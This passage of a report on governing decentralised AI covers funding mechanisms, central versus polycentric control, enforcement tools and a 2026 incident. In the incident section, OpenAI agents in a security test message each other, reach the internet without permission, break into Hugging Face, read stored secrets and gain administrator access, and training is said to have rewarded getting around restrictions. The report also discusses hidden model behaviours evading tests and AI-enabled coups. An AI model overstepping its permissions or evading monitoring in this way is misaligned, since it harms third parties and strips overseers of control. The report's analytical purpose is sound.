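The formula is meant to correct free riding, in which people give too little because each counts only their own benefit. Let cᵢ be donor i's contribution and S the sum of the square roots of all contributions. Under quadratic funding, one more dollar from donor i raises the project's total by about S/√cᵢ dollars. The donor keeps giving until their last dollar brings them exactly $1 of benefit, which happens when an extra dollar of project funding is worth √cᵢ/S dollars to them. These values add up to 1 across all donors, so the last dollar of the project's budget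 is worth exactly $1 to everyone together, which is where an ideal planner would stop.

This proof assumes that people know what a project is worth to them, act independently and can count on the full match. A real matching pool is limited, so organisers usually reduce every match by the same proportion. The next table uses a pool of $1,080, a tenth of what the formula requires. In its last column, the single donor to project C pretends to be 100 people giving $1 each.

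| Project | Gifts | Ideal match | Match from the limited pool | Match after C's donor cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of $1 | $9,900 | $990 | $517 |
| B | 10 of $10 | $900 | $90 | $47 |
| C | 1 of $100 | $0 | $0 | $517 |

Projects compete when the pool is limited, so C's gain comes entirely from A and B, and even honest new supporters of one project reduce the match for the others. Because the match is smaller, donors also no longer have the incentives the proof requires, so the totals aren't ideal even if everybody is honest.

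False identities are the easiest way to cheat. Splitting any gift equally among k accounts multiplies its ideal total by k. In the example, cheating is profitable unless each fake account costs more than about $5 to set up. Stricter identity checks raise that cost but also put off honest donors who value their privacy.

Identity checks don't stop collusion between real people. The owner of project C could give 100 friends $1 each to donate. The match is a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair of $1 donors adds $2, so the 4,950 pairs among 100 donors produce the $9,900. One defence is therefore to pay less for pairs who repeatedly support the same projects. Buterin and colleagues say that variations on their formula can limit its cost and help protect against collusion. Paying less for these pairs may also penalise researchers who give to the same projects because they share an interest.

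Gitcoin, a platform that supports open-source software, has the longest record with the method. In one of its early 2019 rounds, among its first, about 130 people gave roughly $13,000 to 26 projects, and the pool added $25,000. The rounds later grew much larger, and Gitcoin built an identity-scoring system, Passport, to deal with fake accounts. These rounds show that the method can attract many small donors, but not that the donors chose better projects than a panel would have, because nobody ran both methods on the same applications and followed the results.

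Large AI safety funders don't seem to use quadratic funding for their main grants. The nearest case is probably EA Community Choice, a round of about $200,000 that Manifund ran in 2024 and that partly used quadratic matching. It covered community projects across the effective altruism movement, a network of people who try to give as effectively as possible, so it is weak evidence about safety research. Quadratic funding would probably suit public education or widely used software tools better than technical research that few people can judge. It would also leave the field dependent on whoever funded the matching pool.

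## Would central control be safer?

Laws conflict, token votes are weak and grants are uncoordinated because nobody can make a decision about AI that binds everyone else. Some researchers want to create an authority with that power. Others think such an authority would be more dangerous than the problem it solved, or would rather link many smaller authorities.

"Central control" can mean that one company controls its own model, or that one authority controls every company and network. OpenAI has a great deal of control over its own models, but no single authority controls OpenAI, its rivals and every open network.

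### An authority that could halt training everywhere

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, almost anyone could have destroyed a city. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would do so whatever the punishment.

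His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack
- nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake
- people and governments have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

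Bostrom doubts that anyone could change people's motives thoroughly enough, so he thinks a general solution would need much stronger policing and global governance. In his most extreme example, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software checks for signs of an attack. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's income. He does not say whether it would be worth the loss of freedom, and he treats the hypothesis as an open question. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

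Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that companies will build an AI much smarter than people at every mental task before anyone knows how to control it. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement, which has four main parts:

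1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
2. Governments find existing AI processors and track new ones. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep them in a monitored facility.
3. Members restrict research that would lead towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.
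4. Countries that break the rules, or refuse to join, face export controls and sanctions. If those fail, members may disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

These rules would end open training at the scale of recent projects. Covenant-72B would have needed approval, and each participant's eight B200 processors would probably have exceeded the hardware limit.

The restriction on research is the most controversial part, but the limits on computing wouldn't work for long without it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to need approval could match one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

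A halt in one country would also achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by America and China alone might gain a couple of years. They acknowledge that governments don't yet want such an agreement, and that leaders might break it if they suspected a secret project elsewhere.

### The danger of concentrated power

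Supporters of decentralisation worry about who would hold power under central control. Long argues that even companies that only sell AI services could gain too much influence over what people believe. If most schoolchildren learned from AI tutors built on a few models, the owners of those models could shape how a generation thinks about topics such as monopolies. Small countries would depend on models that they could not afford to build and could not regulate effectively.

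Under Long's proposal for joint training, those countries and their citizens could have a share in the model and in decisions about it. The training data and methods would be public, which he thinks would remove the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour. He also expects joint training to weaken the race between companies, because a company would gain more by joining a very large network than by competing with it.

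Long is probably too optimistic on both points. Public training data helps people look for a hidden behaviour, but they would still have to search trillions of fragments of text. The race would weaken only if networks grew far beyond their present size, and even then two large networks could race each other.

A small group might also use AI to seize power. The researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that coups have usually needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. AI systems that could replace these helpers would remove that check, especially if somebody had secretly trained the systems to obey one person.

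Scher and colleagues share this fear but draw the opposite conclusion. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, between one and ten people might control it. They admit that governments could abuse the power to track processors and researchers, but they think the present course is much more likely to end in dictatorship.

In a 2023 essay, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. If people can defend themselves easily, they have less need for a powerful protector. But Buterin still accepts some central control. In 2025 he suggested that the world should be able, as a last resort, to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

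Open decision-making can also spread dangerous knowledge. Clifton and colleagues give the example of a DAO that discovers a way to build human-level AI and has to tell its members before they can vote on it. If each of 1,000 voters had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak would be about 63%. The voters might also be unrepresentative of the public. Clifton and colleagues cite an informal survey of 422 DAO participants, 79% of whom were men aged 20 to 40.

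### Many overlapping authorities

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied "polycentric" systems, in which many decision-makers are formally independent but take account of one another. In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge small American police forces into large ones. Ostrom and her colleagues compared small and large forces and found no case in which a large central department did better on a range of measures than small ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But police work was more efficient in areas where only a few organisations provided crime laboratories and radio services. AI safety might similarly need only a few laboratories to test for the most dangerous abilities and many local bodies to notice harm.

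In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Ostrom (2009) argued that a single global policy was unlikely to create enough trust for people and companies to act together. Cities, regions and countries could try different measures, monitor one another and compare the results. Some could also start before everyone agreed.

Her approach works best when people can see the damage and have time to repair it. A town whose water policy fails can copy its neighbour's. But if a very powerful AI escaped human control, the country where it started and its neighbours might not get a chance to try another policy.

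*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) applies the polycentric approach to AI by dividing the work of oversight. Developers test models, the organisations that use them monitor the effects, regulators set and enforce standards, and the public applies pressure. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that central planners often fail because they suppress practical local knowledge. These are good reasons to involve many people, but the arrangement still needs a rule for whose view prevails when they disagree, such as when an evaluator wants to halt a model and its developer and regulator don't.

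*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looks at earlier international agreements and finds problems with both central and decentralised governance. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to resolve the conflict with climate policy. A central body might have resolved it sooner, but central bodies can also be slow to agree. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a cut in tariffs in eight months, whereas trade talks among 125 parties that began in 1986 took 91 months.

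A central institution gives lobbyists a single target, but in a fragmented system, rich companies and states can more easily afford to attend every meeting. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but that a badly designed one could be worse, partly because an ineffective institution can block attempts to build a better one.

### Where the positions differ

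People disagree about how many reckless parties there are likely to be. An authority could deal individually with the dozen or so companies that can now train a frontier model. If people could train equally dangerous models on home computers, the authority would have to watch millions of people. The argument for surveillance and the reasons to fear it would both be strongest in that case.

The history of nuclear weapons is moderately encouraging. Bostrom notes that only nine states have them, and apparently no terrorist group ever has. Separate governments achieved this with treaties and controls on scarce materials, without a world government, which fits Ostrom's approach fairly well. AI processors are scarce too, but a finished model is much easier to copy than a bomb.

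People also disagree about how far they can trust the central authority. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a permanent catastrophe. Over 30 years, the chance that at least one does so is about 26%. An authority that prevented this, but had a 1% chance per year of falling permanently into the wrong hands, would create a new risk of about the same size over the same period. These percentages are invented, but they show that an authority meant to last for decades has to be very reliable.

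The result depends heavily on whether people could take power back. If they regained control of a captured authority after ten years on average, the authority would be captured about 9% of the time in the long run. If they could never regain control, the chance of permanent capture would reach 63% after a century. Bostrom warns that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better alternative.

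Cihon and colleagues suggest expiry dates and regular renegotiation as safeguards. Scher and colleagues list conditions for ending their halt, such as a long record of solving AI control problems, but leave the details open. The governments on the council would presumably judge whether the world had met those conditions, and they might have reasons to keep their new powers. Bittensor's delayed handover of control is a much smaller example of the same difficulty.

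The remaining disagreement is about whether defence can keep up with attack, as Buterin's plan requires. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be much cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defenders could eventually win, AI might find the flaws in power stations and hospitals before anyone had repaired them all.

### The incidents of 2026

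The best-documented cases of AI agents acting without authority come from large companies with central control over their models. The most serious was the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
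|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an OpenAI agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 to 8 July | After the agents cause an outage, OpenAI investigates and rebuilds the system; tests resume, and the agents get back onto the internet |
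| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 to 21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents; it begins stopping the tests, connects them to the breach and announces its role |

The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also read 956 passwords and other secrets stored at OpenAI. No person had told them to attack either company. They were trying to do well in a very difficult security test, and OpenAI says the break-in did not improve their scores.

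Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, too, had broken into real systems during tests. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal in June also involved an OpenAI agent.

These incidents show that a company can own the model, the computers and the monitoring tools and still lose control of its agents. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack, but the managers who handled the July outage did not understand what those signs meant. The company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

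Central control was more useful once OpenAI understood what had happened. The company isolated the weights of the research model that had led the attack and delayed its largest training runs. Nobody could have isolated the weights of a model that thousands of people had downloaded. But the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research systems, so the controls a company uses to stop its agents can also become a target.

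Supporters of an international halt can fairly say that it would have prevented the breach, since it would have banned training such large models. But the breach doesn't show whether a world authority would respond to early warnings any better than OpenAI did.

Independent organisations also helped. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI admitted its part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt then spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Alabama's attorney general demanded documents, and other states asked OpenAI to preserve its records.

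This is roughly how a polycentric system should work, but most of it happened after the harm, and the investigators needed OpenAI's permission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out which training caused such behaviour and whether a company's fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

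Hugging Face's response to the hack supports Buterin's argument for giving defenders good tools. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the safeguards on closed companies' models could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers to reconstruct about 17,600 events. This also kept the stolen passwords in its records from leaving the company. But attackers can download the same model, and OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

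### Why the record is one-sided

These incidents do not show that centrally run laboratories are more dangerous than open networks. The laboratories have the most capable models, run many agents at once and publish the most about what goes wrong. Covenant-72B has caused no comparable incident, but it is a much weaker model.

A list of known intrusions could make agents run outside laboratories look almost harmless, even if each were more likely to cause an intrusion than a laboratory's agent. Suppose laboratories run 99% of the agents capable of a serious intrusion, and an agent outside the laboratories is ten times as likely to cause one. The outside agents would still cause only about 9% of intrusions. If 80% of the laboratories' intrusions became public but only 10% of the others did, about one published intrusion in 80 would come from outside a laboratory.

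Victims of an AI attack can't always tell which model was responsible. Hugging Face first reported an attack by AI agents without knowing which model had powered them, and OpenAI then disclosed that the model was its own (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). An anonymous person running a downloaded model would have little reason to come forward.

### What would change the argument?

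The case for a world authority would weaken if open-weight models as capable as OpenAI's July agents circulated for a year or two without a rise in serious attacks. That would suggest defence can keep up, at least in computer security. The case would also weaken if governments tried inspecting one another's data centres and the inspectors missed deliberately hidden processors, or if officials used the inspection records against political opponents.

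Long's case would look much stronger if the members of a large network voted to give up a profitable but dangerous use of their model and could enforce the decision. It would look weaker if members kept the model running when they knew it was causing serious harm, or if a few large owners came to control every major network.

Supporters of overlapping authorities should reconsider if investigations keep finding that several bodies each saw part of a warning and left the others to act on it. Their case would be stronger if problems were found sooner at companies with several independent overseers than at similar companies with one.

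Most of these comparisons need better records than anyone now publishes. At present, the developers that disclose the most incidents look the most dangerous. To correct this, researchers would have to count incidents per million hours of agent activity and collect reports from victims and cloud companies as well as developers.

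## What could enforce safety rules where no one is in charge?

Better incident records would show which safety rules people need, but somebody still has to enforce them. In a network without an owner, that could be the participants, the companies that supply their processors and storage, or outsiders who protect the likely victims.

### Safety tests in the scoring

Token networks already pay for measured results, so they could measure safety too. On Bittensor, a subnet's owner could have validators send dangerous requests to each miner's model and cut the pay of any miner whose model answered them.

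Covenant-72B's validator mainly measured text prediction, which is easy to score because the text contains the real next word. Two validators who run the same test therefore get nearly the same number. Harmful behaviour is harder to score because there is no such correct answer to check against. A nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about fatal doses, and reasonable validators could disagree about whether a model should answer it.

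Harmful behaviour can also be rare. If a hidden behaviour appears in one request in 10,000, a validator who sends 1,000 random requests has less than a 10% chance of triggering it. Miners can also train their models to pass any test they have seen. Keeping the test secret would prevent this, but the network would then have to trust whoever kept the secret.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that computer programs, language models and human experts check an AI system's reasoning step by step. These auditors put down deposits and lose money for bad verdicts. In one example, two models give a patient the correct stroke-risk score, but the second confuses his age with his weight and skips a rule. A check of the answers alone would pass both models, although the second could easily get the next patient's score wrong.

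The system was 72.4% accurate in its developers' tests. That was better than the methods they compared it with, but it is too low for automatic penalties. If 10 of every 1,000 answers were harmful, even a checker that was right 95% of the time would wrongly flag about 50 harmless answers while catching nine or ten harmful ones. A network that confiscated deposits on this basis would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. The checker could still help people choose which answers to examine.

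### Deposits that cheaters lose

A deposit deters a participant from breaking a rule if they expect to lose more than they would gain. This holds when pS > G, where p is the chance of detection, S is the deposit and G is the gain.

Suppose a participant can gain $3,000 by skipping a required safety test, with a 20% chance of being caught and losing a $10,000 deposit. The expected loss is only $2,000, so cheating is profitable on average. To deter it, the network would have to raise the chance of detection above 30% or the deposit above $15,000.

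This assumes that cheaters keep their gains even when caught. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for keeping supply-chain records accurate, recommends this as the cautious assumption. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI answers, assumes that detection cancels the gain. The condition is then pS > (1 − p)G, and the probability of detection has to exceed only about 23%.

| Chance of detection | Expected loss of deposit | Deterred if cheaters keep the $3,000? | Deterred if detection cancels the gain? |
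|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2,000 | No | No (expected gain $2,400) |
| 25% | $2,500 | No | Yes (expected gain $2,250) |
| 35% | $3,500 | Yes | Yes (expected gain $1,950) |

Many networks take only part of the deposit for each breach, which weakens the deterrent against repeated cheating. Suppose the chance of detection is 40% and each detection costs the cheater 80% of the remaining deposit. The expected loss from a first breach is $3,200, which exceeds the $3,000 gain and is enough to deter someone who would cheat only once. But a persistent cheater can never lose more than the $10,000 deposit, and four breaches earn $12,000. If the network took the whole deposit and expelled the cheater at the first detection, the cheater would commit 2.5 breaches on average, earning $7,500 and losing $10,000.

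Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) calculated in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* that persistent cheating could raise providers' earnings by roughly 1.5% to 8% on three existing systems, all of which pass the simple one-breach test. These figures come from a model with estimated costs, not from cases of cheating.

In their model, cheating means running a cheaper AI model than the customer paid for. Under EigenAI's rules, other operators can detect this by repeating the request and checking whether every byte of the answer matches. Such a system could enforce a rule that participants run only models an evaluator has approved. It couldn't show whether an approved model was safe, and the network would still have to agree on an evaluator.

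Deposits also do little against people who want to cause harm. Someone who hopes to disable a hospital may accept losing $10,000. Participants can also make detection less likely by covering for one another. The network would then need larger deposits, which would exclude poorer contributors.

### Delays and emergency councils

A delay between a vote and its effect gives people time to find a dangerous change and organise against it, but only if somebody reads the proposal. The person who took over Beanstalk submitted the malicious proposal about a day before carrying it out, and nobody stopped it. Delays also slow repairs, as Compound's token holders discovered when they had to vote on correcting a faulty upgrade.

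Allen and colleagues report that many DAOs have a security council, a small group that can overturn votes through a multisig. This brings back some central control, but the DAO's rules can limit it. In 2024 the ENS DAO created a council that could cancel proposals but not make its own, and set its power to expire after two years. Such a council can block a vote to remove a safety rule, but it can't make the members adopt one.

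Software can also impose limits automatically. Allen and colleagues suggest caps on what an AI agent may spend and "circuit breakers" that suspend its permissions when its behaviour suddenly changes. An agent limited to $500 a day couldn't rent $50,000 of servers overnight. The cap would work only while the agent's money stayed in an account that enforced it, so the account's owner would have to block transfers to ordinary wallets.

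### Why a vote does not change the model

When DAO members vote to change a fee, a smart contract can apply the new fee automatically. An AI model is far too large to run this way, because every computer that maintains a blockchain repeats the chain's calculations. The model therefore runs on other machines. If members vote that it must refuse requests for help with weapons, the blockchain records their decision, but the model's weights stay the same until someone retrains it and the operators install the new version.

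Allen and colleagues describe this as a broken link between the vote and the model. A developer can choose to honour public input. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project involving Anthropic, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model's behaviour, and researchers trained a model on the results. That model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. But the participants had no way to make a company use their principles in its products.

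To repair the link, Allen and colleagues suggest that developers put down deposits and lose them if they can't prove that they trained the model as the members decided. A proof of training could work like this:

1. The developer publishes short cryptographic fingerprints of the starting weights and the training data, without revealing either.
2. After training, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the new weights and a proof that the agreed procedure turns the old weights into the new ones.
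3. A smart contract checks the proof and returns the deposit, or keeps it if no valid proof arrives in time.

Checking such proofs takes seconds or less, but producing them is very slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes on a data-centre processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At three minutes each, 10,000 steps would take almost three weeks to prove on one processor. The tests also used a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving the whole training of a model like Covenant-72B is well beyond current methods.

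*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving a property of the finished model instead of its history. An auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it while keeping the weights secret. For a model with 13 billion weights, the tested parts of the calculation took 131 seconds to prove, and the proving time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. An auditor might use this to check that a model assigns a high probability to refusals after dangerous requests, but the proof would cover only the requests the auditor had thought of.

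Cheaper methods give weaker guarantees:

| Method | What people have to trust |
|---|---|
| Running the training inside secure hardware | The manufacturer, and that nobody has broken the hardware's protection |
| Having several parties repeat the work | That at least one of them is honest |
| Saving the model at intervals and repeating some of the steps | That the sample would reveal cheating |

Repeating the work exactly is difficult because different processors round numbers differently and can produce slightly different weights from the same data. If a network accepts any result that is close enough, a dishonest participant could search the permitted range for weights that make the model behave badly. Allen and colleagues raise this as a possible risk that researchers still need to measure.

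Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer followed the agreed procedure. If the members had agreed on bad training data, the developer could prove that it had used exactly that data.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Most decentralised projects depend on companies that governments can regulate. Governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent a lot of computing power, much as banks identify people who open accounts. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to stop people from splitting a training run among several providers.

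Who has to be checked depends on the spending threshold. A Covenant-72B participant who rented eight processors for a total of $50 an hour would have paid about $108,000 over the full 90 days. A check on anyone who spent more than $50,000 would have covered that participant but not a student who spent $500 on a project. The participant could have avoided the check by splitting the rental among three companies, unless the companies shared their records.

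Sharing records reduces privacy. A central list of who rents processors would reveal companies' plans and could help a government find researchers it disliked. Cloud companies could instead share coded identifiers and reveal a name only after a court order. That would protect most customers, but each customer would need to have the same code across different accounts.

### Registering computers and tracking chips

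In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates what it would cost to hide a training run from regulators. He assumes governments adopt Scher and colleagues' registration limit of 16 H100s, the strictest in current proposals. A developer could stay below the limit at every site and still complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with about $31 million of hardware, or 10²⁶ FLOP with $3.8 billion.

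Rahman estimates that the larger run would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently in a data centre with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. His figures are rough because his simulator extrapolates far beyond any decentralised run completed so far. He proposes counting memory as well as processing power, because some older chips can hold large models while staying under the limit. Counting both would require about five times as many sites for an equally good model and raise the cost of the 10²⁵ run by about half.

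Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are his own judgement, not the results of trials.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered computers | Medium | Medium | Low |
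| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. If the reply arrives within that time, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

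Congress is considering a weaker version of this in the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of advanced processors to China. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Periodic inspections could satisfy the requirement instead. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that owners could move smuggled chips before an inspection they expected.

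The industry's position on tracking is unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

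Location tracking would help more with smuggling than with open training networks, because it can show where a processor is but not whether its owner is using it to train a dangerous model with strangers. Tracking can't be added to most existing chips, so many older processors would stay untracked for years. A registry would also tell the government where private owners keep valuable equipment, and thieves could try to steal that information.

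*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a more basic objection from a critic, Mueller, that governing AI computing would require total control over distributed computing. This seems overstated for frontier training, because officials could track the few large buyers of processors instead of every home computer. The objection applies better to rules for small models.

### Duties on hosts and model repositories

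A model repository could be required to publish safety test results with each model and to remove a model after a credible warning. As with Tornado Cash, removal would mainly reduce casual use. It could also let people who download a model leave a contact address for safety warnings. Making this voluntary would protect privacy, but the people most likely to misuse the model would presumably not sign up.

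Compulsory tests could be hard on small developers. If an outside evaluation cost $20,000, it would add 0.2% to the budget of a $10 million training run but make a $500 fine-tuning project 41 times as expensive. Repositories could run cheap automatic tests on every upload and require a full evaluation only for the most capable models. That requirement would also have to cover small modifications of those models, such as versions with the safeguards removed.

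### Reporting and shared evaluations

Incident reporting laws apply mainly to developers, so their deadlines are of little use if a network has no identifiable developer. Victims, cloud companies and repositories could use a common form to report what happened, which model they suspect and which weakness it exploited. For example, closing the Medicare portal after OpenAI's warning protected it from any model using the same method, including a downloaded one. Reports should stay confidential until the victim has fixed the flaw, because attackers could otherwise use them as instructions.

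Evaluators can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and every government and company can use the results of one good evaluation. Evaluators should also test what the model can do after someone tries to remove its safeguards, because users can do the same. Defenders can learn from shared results which attacks to prepare for, although sharing them doesn't stop anyone from using the model. Results about weapons may need restricted circulation.

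### Whistleblowers

A secret training run spread over many sites needs people to buy, install and repair the computers. If 300 people knew about it and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%. The arithmetic behind the unilateralist's curse helps safety here, because one person can expose a project that the others want to hide.

The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, but the House still had to approve it. The bill would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and forbid employers from punishing them, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill doesn't cover dangerous training runs. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but contributors to a token network usually aren't employees. A law for such networks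 would have to protect anyone with inside knowledge. Rewards would also need another source of money if there was nobody to fine.

### Defences after a model spreads

Kryś and colleagues think government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised AI stays far enough behind the frontier and people develop good defences in time. They and other researchers call for more work on societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand harmful uses of AI. If a frontier model can find flaws in hospital software a year before open models can, hospitals have a year to fix them. To do so, they need access to the frontier model, money for the fixes and staff to install them.

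Some defences can work even if no one knows which AI model an attacker used. Companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, so a person with AI-generated instructions for a virus may still be unable to get the DNA. But in a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Better screening would make it harder to build a virus with the help of any model that people have already downloaded, though it would delay some legitimate research orders.

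### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of their evidence, strongest first. The order is partly a judgement, because much of the evidence comes from other fields.

| Remedy | Who applies it | Best evidence | Does it cover models already released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs and other defences | Software makers, hospitals, DNA suppliers | Routine use in computer security, but DNA screening failed a serious test | Yes |
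| Emergency pause | Holders of a network's keys | Bittensor's halt during the 2024 theft | Only the shared service |
| Whistleblower rewards and protection | Governments | Billions of dollars recovered by the US securities regulator's programme | Partly, by exposing people who misuse them |
| Incident reporting | Developers, victims and hosts | The portal closure after OpenAI's warning | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Governments | American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear sites | No |
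| Shared evaluations | AI safety institutes and independent evaluators | Joint tests, though their effect on harm is hard to measure | Yes |
| Deposits for running an approved model | The network | Existing systems, with weaknesses that Shang and colleagues calculated | Only on machines in the network |
| Delayed upgrades | The network | Mixed results in financial DAOs | No |
| Customer checks and registration | Cloud companies and governments | Similar rules in banking, and Rahman's simulations | Partly, if users rent processors |
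| Duties on repositories | Repositories and regulators | Tornado Cash's code removal, which left the contracts running | New downloads only |
| Chip tracking | Chip makers and governments | Foster's account of what Nvidia told him | Partly, on new chips |
| Safety tests in scoring | Validators | Early tests of AI auditors | Only models that seek rewards |
| Proof of training | Developers | Laboratory tests of small updates | No |

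The emergency pause ranks high because it has worked, but it depended on a central group that could stop the chain. A network without such a group would have to rely more on deposits, delays and safety scoring, for which the evidence is weaker. Once people have copied a model's weights, governments can do more by funding repairs, screening, evaluations and a common reporting system than by waiting for networks to perfect their own rules.
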